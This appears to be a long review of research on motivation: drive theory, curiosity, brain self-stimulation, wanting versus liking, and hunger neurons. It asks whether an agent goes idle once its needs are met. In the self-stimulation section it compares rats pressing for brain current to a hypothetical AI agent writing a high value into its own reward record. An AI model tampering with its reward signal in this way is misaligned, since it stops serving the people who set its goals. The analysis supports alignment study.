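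Eder and colleagues think that the main motive was curiosity about the shocks. They also point to the lower rate in the second experiment, where people already knew how each shock felt. That evidence is weak, because the difference between 62 out of 70 and 47 out of 59 could easily be due to chance. They also cannot rule out that a strong shock is a better distraction than a weak one. Their results count against the simplest relief explanation, in which people press the button to escape an unpleasant state with as little pain as possible.

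### The curiosity drive and its critics

Drive theorists could accept nearly all of these results by adding a drive, such as an exploratory drive that a monkey reduces by looking out of the window. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* distinguishes two versions of this defence from the 1950s. In boredom theory, associated with Myers and Miller and with Glanzer, animals explore to get a change of stimulation. In curiosity theory, associated with Montgomery and with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, something new arouses curiosity and exploring satisfies it. Berlyne later accepted both motives. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* explains that he distinguished exploring out of boredom, in search of anything new, from exploring to settle a particular uncertainty.

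*Piquing Curiosity* describes a class of theories that still use this defence. In these theories, not knowing something is unpleasant because the unknown might be dangerous, and finding out is rewarding because it ends the discomfort.

Explaining behaviour by adding a drive can easily be circular. If the only evidence for an exploratory drive is that animals explore, the drive is just another name for the behaviour and doesn't explain or predict it. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* makes this point with an experiment by Premack, in which children learned a response in order to play pinball. A theorist free to add drives could explain this with a pinball drive. Hunger does not have this problem, because an experimenter can count the hours since a rat's last meal and predict in advance how hard it will work.

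Measuring the supposed drive separately from the exploring avoids circular reasoning, and Butler did this with monkeys. He kept them in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours and then unlocked a small door. The longer they had been shut in, the more often they opened it. Monkeys kept in the dark pressed a lever for a flash of light more often the longer they had been there. They pressed less when the box was already bright, or when they had just been watching a flashing light. Rats that controlled the lighting in their cage gave themselves a nearly constant amount of light each day. These results resemble hunger and satiation, and a drive theory does predict them. Butler concluded that animals have a drive for stimulation and for changes in it. He argued that calling this curiosity assumes more than the data require, since an animal that seeks stimulation may learn about the world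 only as a by-product.

So boredom theory has some substance, but it has trouble explaining why an animal that is bored with one object still explores another. A chimpanzee that has lost interest in one object will start handling again as soon as it gets a new one. If handling the first object had satisfied a general need for stimulation, the second should have had little effect. The second object seems to be an incentive that attracts the chimpanzee in its own right.

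An experiment with rats tested whether they were attracted to novelty or just avoiding what was familiar. The experimenters held each rat behind a glass door in the stem of a T-maze, where it could see one black arm and one white arm. They then removed the rat, replaced one arm so that both were the same colour, and let the rat choose. The rat had seen both colours equally, so avoiding the familiar would have given it no reason to prefer either arm. Almost every rat entered the arm that had changed.

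Curiosity theory has a different weakness. If a new place arouses an uncomfortable drive to explore, an animal could avoid the discomfort by staying away. But Montgomery's rats learned to choose the arm that led to the unexplored maze, and people buy detective novels to be made curious. In *The psychology of curiosity*, a review of the field, Loewenstein (1994) notes that earlier theories could not explain why people seek out curiosity. His own account still treats curiosity as a kind of deprivation, which arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge.

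Exploration also often raises arousal, the general level of alertness and excitement. Berlyne and others observed that people and animals seek out things that frighten them a little, provided they can keep a safe distance. Strong fear suppresses exploration. Rats that have been shocked in a maze freeze instead of exploring it, and a monkey that has just seen a large dog close up will not open the door to look out. Infant chimpanzees back away from a strange object at first, but explore more and more as they repeatedly encounter new objects.

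Hebb proposed that animals work towards a middle level of arousal, finding an increase rewarding when arousal is low and a decrease rewarding when it is high. A rat on an electrified floor would therefore find a decrease rewarding, as Hull held, but a student in an isolation chamber would find an increase rewarding. The proposal also explains Hebb's observation that people go to great trouble to get into more trouble, for example by taking up golf or bridge. It is hard to test, because an experimenter has to know both the animal's present level of arousal and its preferred one. It also seems to be wrong about hunger. Hungry animals should already be over-aroused and avoid novelty, but they tend to respond to it more.

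In the 1940s Hebb had thought that psychology needed no concept of drive, because nerve cells are active without outside stimulation. On that view, psychologists needed to explain why animals are ever inactive. He changed his mind because of the isolation study. If thinking kept itself going, the students should have been able to think clearly for days with nothing to look at, but they could not do so for even an afternoon. He concluded that a brain needs background arousal to work properly, and he was willing to call that arousal drive.

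Robert White, an American psychologist, moved further from Hull in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), where he argued that much of what animals and children do is aimed at having an effect on their surroundings. He called this motive "effectance" and the ability it builds "competence". A baby that drops a spoon over and over, for example, is finding out what it can make happen. White rejected the idea of an exploratory drive because animals often explore when they lack nothing. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace White's idea back to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the pleasure of being a cause. On this view, hunger and thirst mostly interrupt an animal's activity, whereas Hull had treated them as its source.

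White's motive, like a curiosity drive, can be circular if the only sign of it is the behaviour it explains. Still, if animals have this motive, they should prefer things that respond to them. Mice given a fixed lever and a movable one overwhelmingly touched the movable one, and the monkeys preferred the screws that came out. But a lever that moves also provides a change in stimulation, so Butler's theory predicts the same choice. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to compare changes the animal caused with identical changes it didn't cause.

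### Satisfied animals that could not reach their own signals

Whichever of these theories is right, the experiments contradict the last step of the go-quiet hypothesis, that nothing else moves an agent once the pressure of its goals has gone. Fed and comfortable animals explore, handle and watch things, and people in similar circumstances ask for stock-market reports. A drive theorist can reply that they were under pressure from boredom. That reply preserves step one of the hypothesis, but if meeting one need leaves an animal with another that nobody had listed, then nobody can predict that an agent will fall idle merely because its known needs are met.

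However, the evidence is biased towards activity. Many of the monkeys lived in bare cages or sat in plain boxes, and the isolated students had almost nothing to perceive. Experiments in these conditions can show that a need for stimulation exists, but they are a poor measure of how strong it is in an animal that has company and space. Interest also fades when nothing changes, as it did for the macaques and for the students with the shock buttons.

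None of these animals could change its own signals, so the experiments don't test the middle steps of the hypothesis. A monkey in Butler's box could relieve its boredom only by opening the door. Given a lever that switched the boredom off, it might have pressed that instead and sat quietly in the dark. The two kinds of theory predict different results here. If monkeys look out of windows because monotony is unpleasant, the lever would work as well as the view, and an animal that could set both hunger and boredom to zero might do nothing at all. If they want to see what is outside, or to make something happen, switching off the boredom would not give them what they want.

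## Electrical self-stimulation of the brain

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner, who worked under Donald Hebb at McGill University, gave rats a lever that sent a brief pulse of current through an electrode in their brains. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* that rats with the electrode in certain regions would press the lever repeatedly with no other reward.

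Electrical self-stimulation is the closest animal counterpart to an AI agent with access to its own reward channel. A hungry rat normally has to find food before its brain registers anything good, but the electrode produces that effect without food. Shizgal argues in *On the neural computation of utility* that the pulse imitates the signal the brain uses to record how valuable something is, but carries no information about what the thing is. The rat learns that the lever delivers something worth having but cannot tell what it is. An agent that could write a high number into its own reward record would be in much the same position.

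The comparison is imperfect. The rat did not have to find the shortcut, because the experimenters built it and put the rat next to it. The electrode also adds a signal of reward, whereas an agent that quiets a goal removes a signal of need. In Hull's theory the two are equivalent, because all reward is drive reduction. Brain stimulation gave psychologists a way to test this claim.

### How hard the rats pressed, and what stopped them

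According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, the discovery began when Olds, who was new to the operation, put an electrode meant for the midbrain well forward of it. He switched on the current occasionally as the rat wandered about a tabletop, and noticed that the rat kept returning to where the current had come on. In a 1956 magazine article, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds describes leading this rat to almost any spot he liked by giving it a small pulse for each step in the right direction. He then kept it from food for a day and put it in a T-maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received a pulse halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, where it always stopped without going on to the food.

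The 1954 experiment put rats in a box with a large lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the lever delivered current for three hours and then nothing for half an hour, so the researchers could compare the two periods. The first rat in the box pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single pulse, given without a lever press, was enough to start it pressing again.

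Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, mapped where in the brain the effect occurs. Of 76 electrodes scattered through the middle and front of the brain, 36 made rats seek more stimulation, 11 made them avoid it and 29 did neither. The rate of pressing depended heavily on the site. Many of the best sites were in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and thirst.

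| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain (tegmentum) | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Forebrain | About 200 to 3,000 |
| No rewarding current | About 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |

Each press gave at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go before it could press again. At 7,000 presses an hour, it was pressing almost twice a second.

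The reason rats stopped pressing also depended on the electrode's site. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept up the same rate through daily one-hour sessions for months. In a 48-hour session, one of them pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds concluded that these rats stopped only when physically exhausted. Some rats with forebrain electrodes did seem to become satiated. One pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day.

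Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid between two levers. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. Olds later reported in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that rats would press one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second pedal that stimulated their brains. Shizgal describes rats that could start a long train of pulses with one lever and end it with another. When the site and current were chosen to avoid unpleasant side effects, the rats left the second lever alone, and if the experimenter interrupted the current, they rushed back to restart it.

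The current seems to have acted on the brain's normal reward system. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. At a site elsewhere in the brain, pressing depended on testosterone. A castrated rat stopped pressing as its testosterone level fell, and started again after an injection. Testosterone tended to reduce pressing at sites where hunger increased it, and vice versa, which suggests that the circuits for food and sex are partly separate.

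Olds thought the map was evidence against drive reduction. He reasoned that if stimulating a large part of the brain is rewarding, the brain can't be working mainly to lower its own excitation. But exciting one group of nerve cells can inhibit another, which weakens this argument. Olds himself later thought it possible, though unproven, that reward works by inhibition. A better test would use an electrode with a known effect on a particular drive.

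### Pressing at the expense of food and water

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) showed that rats would keep stimulating their brains during their only chance to eat that day. Olds's essay describes an experiment of this kind, in which rats had 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When a second pedal offered brain stimulation, the rats almost completely gave up food and would have starved if the experimenter hadn't stepped in.

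The result holds only under certain conditions. The stimulation was intense and continuously available, and the rats could eat only during the same 45 minutes each day. A rat that preferred the current for those 45 minutes therefore missed a whole day's food, but it would have missed much less if food had been available all day. The electrode also had to be in an effective site, and most of these lay along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the side of the hypothalamus.

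These rats might seem to behave as the go-quiet hypothesis predicts. In another 1965 study, Spies suggested that the current triggered the brain's own signal that food had arrived and so relieved hunger without food, which would count as signal relief.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this idea on 16 rats. The rats first learned to press a lever for water in daily half-hour sessions after 23½ hours without any. A second lever, on the opposite wall, then gave them brain stimulation. Over four days, eight of the rats almost totally neglected the water, while the other eight went on drinking. After a rest, Rossi and Stutz repeated the procedure with food, and the same eight rats neglected it.

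In the crucial test, Rossi and Stutz gave the rats the current without requiring them to press a lever for it. They had recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and they played the same pattern of pulses back into its brain while only the food or water lever was working. If the current relieved hunger or thirst, the rats should have pressed less for food or water, as they had before. They didn't press less, and the rats that had nearly given up eating now worked for food at about their normal rate.

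The rats that neglected food therefore preferred the current even though it didn't relieve their hunger. They were still motivated to get food, but whenever they had to choose, they pressed the lever that gave the stronger reward. It remains uncertain why only half of the rats neglected food. Seven of those eight had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, and none of the others did, but the eight had also pressed fastest for the current before the competition began. The experiment can't separate the effect of the electrode site from that of the reward's strength.

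### Electrodes that caused both hunger and reward

By the time Olds began his experiments, researchers knew of two places in the hypothalamus that affect eating. Electrical stimulation at the side of the hypothalamus, in what they called the feeding centre, makes a rat eat voraciously, and damage there makes the rat stop eating. Stimulation of the satiety centre, nearer the middle, stops a meal, and damage there leads to obesity.

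According to drive theory, hunger is unpleasant, so stimulating the feeding centre should make a rat feel worse, and the rat should avoid a lever that does this. Stimulating the satiety centre should feel like the end of a good meal, so the rat should press a lever for it.

Experiments found the opposite. In 1958 Olds reported that rats usually pressed at extremely high rates for stimulation from electrodes that increased eating, but pressed much more slowly for those that reduced it. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (Margules and Olds, 1962) reported that every rat that ate when its feeding centre was stimulated also pressed eagerly for the stimulation, and that the researchers could not produce the eating without the reward. Depriving the rats of food often made them press much more. Hoebel and Teitelbaum (1962) also found that one electrode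 could produce both eating and reward, and *Biophysics of Intracranial Self-Stimulation*, by Angermeier and Neill, notes that it did so at the same strengths of current. Rats avoided stimulation of the satiety centre.

Angermeier and Neill point out that if the stimulated rat is really hungry, it is pressing the lever to make itself hungry, which contradicts drive reduction. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this perhaps the most compelling evidence that moved psychologists away from drive theories. He adds that such electrodes could also trigger drinking, sex or parental behaviour. Because the same current increased the apparent drive and served as the reward, the reward could not have been a reduction in that drive.

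A drive theorist has several ways to resist this conclusion:

- **The eating might be a mere reflex.** The current might have set off chewing and swallowing without any hunger. But Neal Miller, at that time the leading defender of drive reduction, found with his colleagues that stimulation in the feeding centre would also make an animal work for food that was not in front of it, which is hard to call a reflex.
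- **The electrode might reach two systems at once.** An electrode excites cells at least half a millimetre away, so it might switch on an unpleasant hunger and a separate, stronger reward. Margules and Olds never managed to get the eating alone, but that doesn't rule out two closely mixed sets of cells.
- **The current might relieve some other drive.** Olds raised this possibility himself in 1958. It is as hard to disprove as the exploratory drive was.

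The second reply is the best of the three, and the food-and-water experiment gives it some support. Rossi and Stutz tested whether their electrodes caused eating, drinking or gnawing. None did, although the current was rewarding enough to keep half of the rats from their food. Stimulation can therefore be rewarding without causing eating. But the reply still counts against Hull's drive theory, which needed reward to be a fall in drive. If a strong reward can override a rising drive, the reward is not a fall in that drive.

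The electrodes may not have produced hunger itself, so it is too simple to say that the rats were making themselves hungry. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968), among others, showed that stimulation through one electrode could produce several kinds of behaviour. A current that makes a rat eat on one occasion and do something else on another can't be a pure hunger signal.

To explain both findings, Berridge argues that the current raised "wanting", the pull that rewards and their cues exert, which can occur separately from the pleasure they give. A stimulated rat would then be drawn to whatever was available, whether food, water or a mate, and also to the lever. On this view, natural hunger works mainly by making food more attractive.

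Experiments with ordinary hunger support him. Rats do not eat more when they return to a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, although they should if the place revived an unpleasant drive. But a cue that was present when they ate while hungry can later make them eat even when they are full. Reducing the body's need for food doesn't always stop eating. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

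### An attempt to save drive

Deutsch and Howarth (1963) proposed that each pulse rewards the lever press that produced it and also creates a drive for another pulse. In their theory, this drive fades quickly, but while it lasts it sends the rat to the lever, which the reward has taught it to press.

This explains some odd features of self-stimulation. Food reduces hunger, so a feeding rat eventually stops, but if every pulse renews the drive for the next one, the rat never has enough. When the experimenter cuts the current, the drive fades and the rat soon gives up, as Olds's first rat did after about seven presses. A free pulse restores the drive, which is why one was enough to start the rat pressing again. Stein's theory was similar, except that the end of each pulse leaves an unpleasant rebound, which the next press relieves. Olds compared pressing, under this kind of explanation, to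 scratching a mosquito bite.

If the drive fades quickly, a rat that has had no stimulation since the day before should have no reason to hurry. Olds had already tested this with rats that ran through a maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains. The first run of each day came about 24 hours after the last pulse. That run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. The rats evidently remembered where the stimulation was and went straight to it.

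Olds treated this as a refutation, but the rats in that experiment had gone 24 hours without food. On Hull's theory, hunger could have supplied the energy for a habit learned through brain stimulation. A cleaner test would use rats with no other strong drive.

Shizgal describes a different problem for Deutsch and Howarth's view that the pulses create a drive. A rat given free pulses at the start of a runway becomes highly alert and sprints to the lever at the far end, which fits their view. But if the experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat learns within a few trials that there is nothing to run for. After the same free pulses, it now sniffs around casually, lies down and yawns. If the pulses had created a drive, the rat ought to have been restless. Shizgal compares the pulse to a good hors d'oeuvre, which makes a guest look for the waiter only if there might be more.

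Deutsch's idea kept some supporters. Angermeier and Neill varied the frequency and length of the pulses and concluded in favour of a two-factor model, the type that includes both Deutsch's and Stein's theories. They noticed signs of pleasure and distress in the same sessions. But they studied only one rat, and how fast it pressed is weak evidence of what made it come back the next day.

Even if the theory were right, it would give little support to the go-quiet hypothesis. It keeps the claim that drive makes the animal act, but only by supposing that the reward restores the drive, so an agent built that way would never come to rest.

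### People with electrodes

Doctors have also implanted electrodes in patients, including people with severe psychosis, Parkinson's disease, untreatable pain and cancer. Olds wrote that the patients' reports were often confused but repeatedly positive, and that patients stimulated themselves. Berridge describes psychiatric patients who pressed a button to activate their electrodes and had sudden urges to drink or have sex when the current was on. This resembles the pattern in rats, although he doubts that the electrodes gave much pleasure.

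Two later cases, in which neither patient became passive, suggest that such urges are only loosely tied to particular objects. When doctors first switched on one woman's electrode, she talked without pause, and with further stimulation she said she was in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. The other patient, a man in Germany, realised that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and he went the next day.

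These are single cases, and the older work raises serious ethical problems. It is doubtful that someone with a severe psychosis could freely agree to experimental brain surgery. Olds acknowledged that long-term electrodes cause scarring that can lead to epilepsy, and he thought that only an acute medical need could justify them. Consent is also hard to judge during stimulation. If stimulation makes a person want more of it, their asking for more is poor evidence that it is doing them good.

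### Active, but not loyal to the world

Direct access to a reward signal did not make the rats idle. Most of their behavior, including their work to secure the supply, fits the prediction that an agent will pursue its signal without end. Olds's first rat went to sleep only after Olds turned off the current, whereas an agent that went quiet because its goals had been satisfied would rest while it still had the signal. Rats with forebrain electrodes came closest to this. They slowed down when they could press the lever all day, so satiation is possible at some sites even when the reward is artificial.

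Half of the rats in the food-and-water experiment neglected what they needed to live, which does not support expecting a capable agent to keep pursuing outcomes in the world. But this does not show that the rats chose a signal over survival, because a rat cannot know what an electrode is. Each rat pressed the lever by accident, found the result rewarding and pressed again, so the stimulation itself trained the habit. The experiments do not show whether an agent that understood the lever beforehand, and judged it by its current goals, would press it at all.

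The electrode experiments also did not test what happens when a need signal actually stops. The rats that neglected food were still hungry, and they worked for it as soon as they no longer had to choose between food and stimulation. An experimenter has to reduce the hunger signal itself to find out whether relief alone is rewarding and whether a relieved animal then rests.

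## Drug, lesion and hunger-neuron studies of wanting and liking

Many of the electrodes that rewarded rats also made them eat, so it was hard to study reward and hunger separately. Later researchers found ways to change one at a time. They used drugs and lesions to remove dopamine, a chemical messenger that many of the rewarding electrodes had indirectly released. More recently, they learned to switch on a mouse's hunger with light. These tools let them ask whether relief is rewarding by itself and what an animal does when a need signal stops.

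### How a need makes food attractive

Psychologists had an alternative to Hull's theory before they had these tools. Robert Bolles argued around 1970 that animals act on learned expectations of good and bad outcomes, not under pressure from a drive. According to Berridge, Dalbir Bindra then proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract, and Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the state of the body. The smell of bread, for example, is harder to ignore before lunch than after.

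The result was incentive theory, which holds that hunger raises the value of food and of anything that predicts food, and that these attract the animal. Part of this is familiar from experience, since food tastes better when people are hungry and cool air feels better when they are hot. Hull had instead argued that hunger drives the animal to act, and that food is rewarding because it stops that drive.

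The theory resembles Hull's last equation, in which drive multiplied incentive, but Hull's drive energised every habit, whereas in this theory hunger mainly raises the value of food. Hull also assumed that food gets its value from ending hunger, which is not the case in this theory.

The two accounts differ over how rewarding food should be when an animal cannot taste it. Miller and Kessen's rats learned a maze for milk delivered by tube, but Berridge cites later work in which this kind of feeding was a weak reward. In some experiments, rats never learned to press a bar for nutrients sent straight to the stomach or for a taste of saccharin alone, but they did learn when a press delivered both. In studies where rats did work for stomach feeding, they earned only about 30% of the calories they normally ate. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk in the stomach but ran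 to a place where they could drink it.

Hull's supporters could fairly reply that nutrients in the stomach take time to dull hunger, so the reward came late. To answer them, researchers had to manipulate the brain's signals, whose timing they could control.

### Pleasure without pursuit

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, divided reward into two parts. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction when a reward arrives. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue. They use quotation marks to distinguish these processes from conscious feelings and deliberate plans. A person can decide to go to the dentist without feeling any pull to go, and an addict can feel a strong pull towards a drug they have decided to give up.

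Researchers measure "wanting" by how readily an animal approaches, works for or consumes something. To measure "liking", they put a little liquid into the animal's mouth and watch its face. Human babies respond to sweetness by licking their lips and moving their tongues rhythmically, and to bitterness by gaping and shaking their heads. Apes and rats share some of these expressions. Because the experimenter delivers the taste, even an animal that makes no effort to eat can show whether it enjoys food.

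In the 1980s Berridge, like most researchers, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise had proposed this because animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food, as if it had lost its appeal. Berridge's team therefore expected these drugs to weaken rats' facial reactions to sugar, but the reactions stayed the same. The team then used a chemical to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. These rats no longer tried to eat, but their faces still showed normal pleasure at a sweet taste.

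A rat that ignores food in front of it looks like the idle agent of the go-quiet hypothesis, but its need for food hasn't been relieved. If an unmet need were enough to make an animal eat, these rats should have eaten. They were idle because food no longer attracted them, which resembles goal removal more than signal relief.

The lesion might have left the animals unable to move properly, since dopamine is important for movement. Results from milder treatments make this less likely to be the full explanation. John Salamone noted around 1990 that moderate suppression of dopamine often made animals put less effort into getting food without necessarily making them eat less.

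Stimulation, by contrast, increased wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) used the kind of electrodes that had been a problem for Hull's theory because they caused both eating and reward. The current made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no more pleasure, which suggests that it didn't make the food taste better. This result fits Shizgal's account of the electrode as an imitation of value, because a signal can make something worth pursuing without making it pleasant.

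Pleasure has its own, smaller circuitry. Berridge's group found "hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where injecting opioids or some related chemicals doubles or triples the facial reactions to sweetness. The same injections just outside a hotspot make the rat eat more without enjoying the food more. Dopamine doesn't increase "liking" even inside a hotspot.

### A disgusting cue that became attractive

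If needs directly change what attracts an animal, a new need should change its behaviour before it has learned anything about how to meet that need. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not Berridge's long-standing collaborator Terry.)

Experimenters first taught rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would deliver a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The taste disgusted the rats, and they soon shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium overnight and imitated the hormonal signals of salt hunger. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so these rats had never been short of it before.

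The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled and licked the metal before they had tasted the salt again. They acted as if the lever signaled sugar, even though in their experience it had only signaled something horrible. Brain areas that produce or receive dopamine also became much more active when the rats met the lever in this state.

A theory in which a cue stores only the average of past outcomes cannot explain this, because every past outcome was bad. Berridge argues that a planning system would also have failed, since it would need to taste the salt in the new state before revising its value. But a rat that remembers "lever means salt", and whose brain is built to value salt when sodium is low, could work out the lever's new value without another taste. The experiment shows that value depends on present need, but it is weaker evidence about which brain system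 calculates that value. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also builds in this dependence, by computing reward from the body's current needs.

The salt experiment is hard for drive reduction to explain. The lever had never reduced a need in these rats, so on Hull's theory they had no rewarded habit of approaching it for drive to energise. The experiment also shows how a need can create a want. Before the drugs took effect, the rats had no wish for salt that an outsider could have satisfied or removed.

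Motivation depends on cues as much as on internal state. Amphetamine injected into a rat's nucleus accumbens, a region that dopamine cells supply, keeps dopamine high there for about an hour. But the rat's effort surges only when a cue for sugar comes on, and it falls back within a minute or so of the cue ending. Drive theory would predict steady pressure to act for as long as the internal state lasts.

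### Addiction and Parkinson's medication

According to drive-reduction theory, addicts take a drug to relieve the misery of withdrawal. Some researchers still defend a version of this explanation, in which repeated drug use leaves the brain's reward system underactive, so addicts need the drug to feel normal.

However, people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to the drug and its cues in susceptible people, sometimes for years. Craving can then grow stronger while pleasure fades. In one experiment, cocaine users under some conditions worked for cocaine infusions in preference to salt water, even when the doses were too weak for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. This is hard to explain as a search for pleasure or noticeable relief.

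Experiments with other volunteers also separate wanting from liking. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced how much people said they wanted more cocaine, heroin or food, but not how much they said they liked them. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, did not make ordinary people report more pleasure.

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and some newer medicines compensate by acting directly on dopamine receptors. According to Berridge, 15% or more of patients on these medicines develop compulsions, especially at high doses, such as gambling, shopping, pursuing sex or hobbies, or taking more medicine than prescribed. Many have more than one compulsion. The urges usually subside when doctors reduce or stop the medicine. The patients do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before.

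This is good evidence that a drug acting on dopamine receptors can create strong wants in people with no history of addiction. It is less clear that the patients get no extra pleasure, since that relies on their own reports, and Berridge acknowledges that people's reports about their motives can be wrong. He also originated the theory that his account of the patients supports. Still, directly stimulating part of their reward system led the patients to pursue more things rather than come to rest.

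### Dopamine as a teaching signal

The main rival to incentive salience treats dopamine as a lesson about the future. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys and found that they responded less to reward itself than to the difference between the reward and what the monkey expected. Theorists recognised a quantity from reinforcement learning, the prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*

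Here *r* is the reward at this moment, *V* is the future reward the animal had expected, *V*′ is what it expects from now on, and γ is the discount rate. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and ignore discounting. At first the juice is unexpected, so the error δ when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned the pattern, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light. The juice is now expected, so δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when it arrives and −1 if it doesn't. Schultz's cells followed this pattern. Their burst of firing moved from the juice to the light, and their firing dipped when the juice was missing.

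On this account, dopamine changes what an animal expects and does next time, whereas on Berridge's it changes how strongly a cue motivates the animal now. Wise's original observation fits the teaching account quite well, because an animal without dopamine might respond as if each meal were disappointing and gradually give up. The amphetamine experiment fits Berridge's account better. The rats got no sugar during that test, so they had no new reward to learn from, yet extra dopamine immediately made the old cue more powerful.

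The accounts are compatible in principle, because one dopamine signal could both drive learning and make rewards attractive. New evidence from mice supported a role for dopamine in present behaviour without ruling out a role in learning. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (late 2026), Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues used a drug to activate the mice's hunger cells, then silenced their dopamine cells for only the first five minutes after food appeared. The mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the dopamine cells from the tenth to the fifteenth minute had no effect.

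In another version, the researchers silenced the dopamine cells only when a mouse approached food. The mice approached as often as before but ate less. If dopamine is what draws mice to food, we might expect fewer approaches, but the silencing began only after an approach had started.

Learning could also explain these results. Switching off dopamine cells just as a mouse reaches its food imitates the dip in dopamine activity that follows a missing reward, and might teach the mouse that the food is worse than expected. Other findings in the same study also point to learning. When the researchers activated the hunger cells and offered unfamiliar chocolate pellets, the dopamine response was modest the first time and much larger once the mice knew the food. It is still unclear how much of dopamine's effect on a meal comes from learning and how much from an immediate change in the motivation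 to eat.

### Hunger that mice avoid

The best modern evidence for Hull comes from AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. Fasting activates these cells, and they are the closest thing yet found to a hunger signal. BIDMC's *Researchers Discover How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice* (2021), a press release from a Boston hospital, explains that artificially activating them makes a recently fed mouse eat as if it had gone without food for days. Researchers can do this by genetically altering the cells to respond to light, then shining a laser on them through a fine optical fibre.

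Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, used this method to test whether the signal is unpleasant. When they activated the neurons while mice tasted a particular flavour or spent time in a particular place, the mice later avoided that flavour or place. When they silenced the neurons in hungry mice, the mice came to prefer the flavours and places paired with the silencing.

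The second result is especially important because silencing the cells changed the hunger signal without giving the mice extra food, so their need remained. This signal relief was enough to teach them a preference, as Hull's revised definition of reinforcement predicts.

*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that the timing of this fall matters. Mice normally learn to eat more in a place where they have previously eaten while hungry. They did not learn this when a laser kept the hunger neurons active throughout training, which suggests that the neurons have to switch off for the mouse to learn.

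Bradford Lowell, whose laboratory has studied these neurons for years, draws a conclusion close to Hull's. In Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice* (2021), he suggests that animals eat and drink because they have learned that doing so quiets the neurons and the bad feelings they cause. He thinks dieting is hard because dieters have to live with those feelings.

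### Hunger that mice switch on

When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, its hunger neurons fall nearly silent within seconds, often before it takes a bite. The mouse still eats, though it would have little reason to start if it ate only to silence those neurons.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, reproduced this sequence in well-fed mice. They activated the neurons with a laser while no food was present, then switched the laser off and offered food. After one minute of stimulation, mice ate an average of 0.34 grams in the following hour, compared with 0.14 grams without stimulation. After an hour of stimulation, they ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Waiting half an hour between the laser and the food made only a modest difference. The mice also worked for food after the laser was off,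 pressing the lever that delivered it an average of 223 times and a dummy lever 28 times.

So a hunger signal can stop while the behaviour it drives continues. The signal's effect seems to build up elsewhere in the brain and fade slowly, and a defender of Hull could say that the real drive is there. Gut feedback also matters, because the neurons stay silent for long only if the mouse eats, so a mouse that just looked at food would soon feel hungry again. But even if the real drive is elsewhere in the brain, an experimenter who turned off the hunger signal would have to wait for the behaviour to stop.

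Chen and colleagues then gave mice a lever that turned on hunger by activating the neurons for five seconds per press. After three nights with the lever and unlimited food, six mice pressed it far more than a dummy lever. They repeatedly pressed the lever and then ate, consuming about 1.5 grams per session, compared with 0.39 grams with the laser disconnected.

Hull's theory implied that an animal should not learn an action that only raises its drive. These mice seem to have done so, but food was available, and a drive theorist could argue that they made themselves hungry to get more relief from eating. The next tests partly support this argument. Mice that had trained with food kept pressing even in a session without any, while a second group that had trained without food barely pressed. The mice therefore sought hunger because they had learned to associate it with eating, not because it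 was rewarding in itself.

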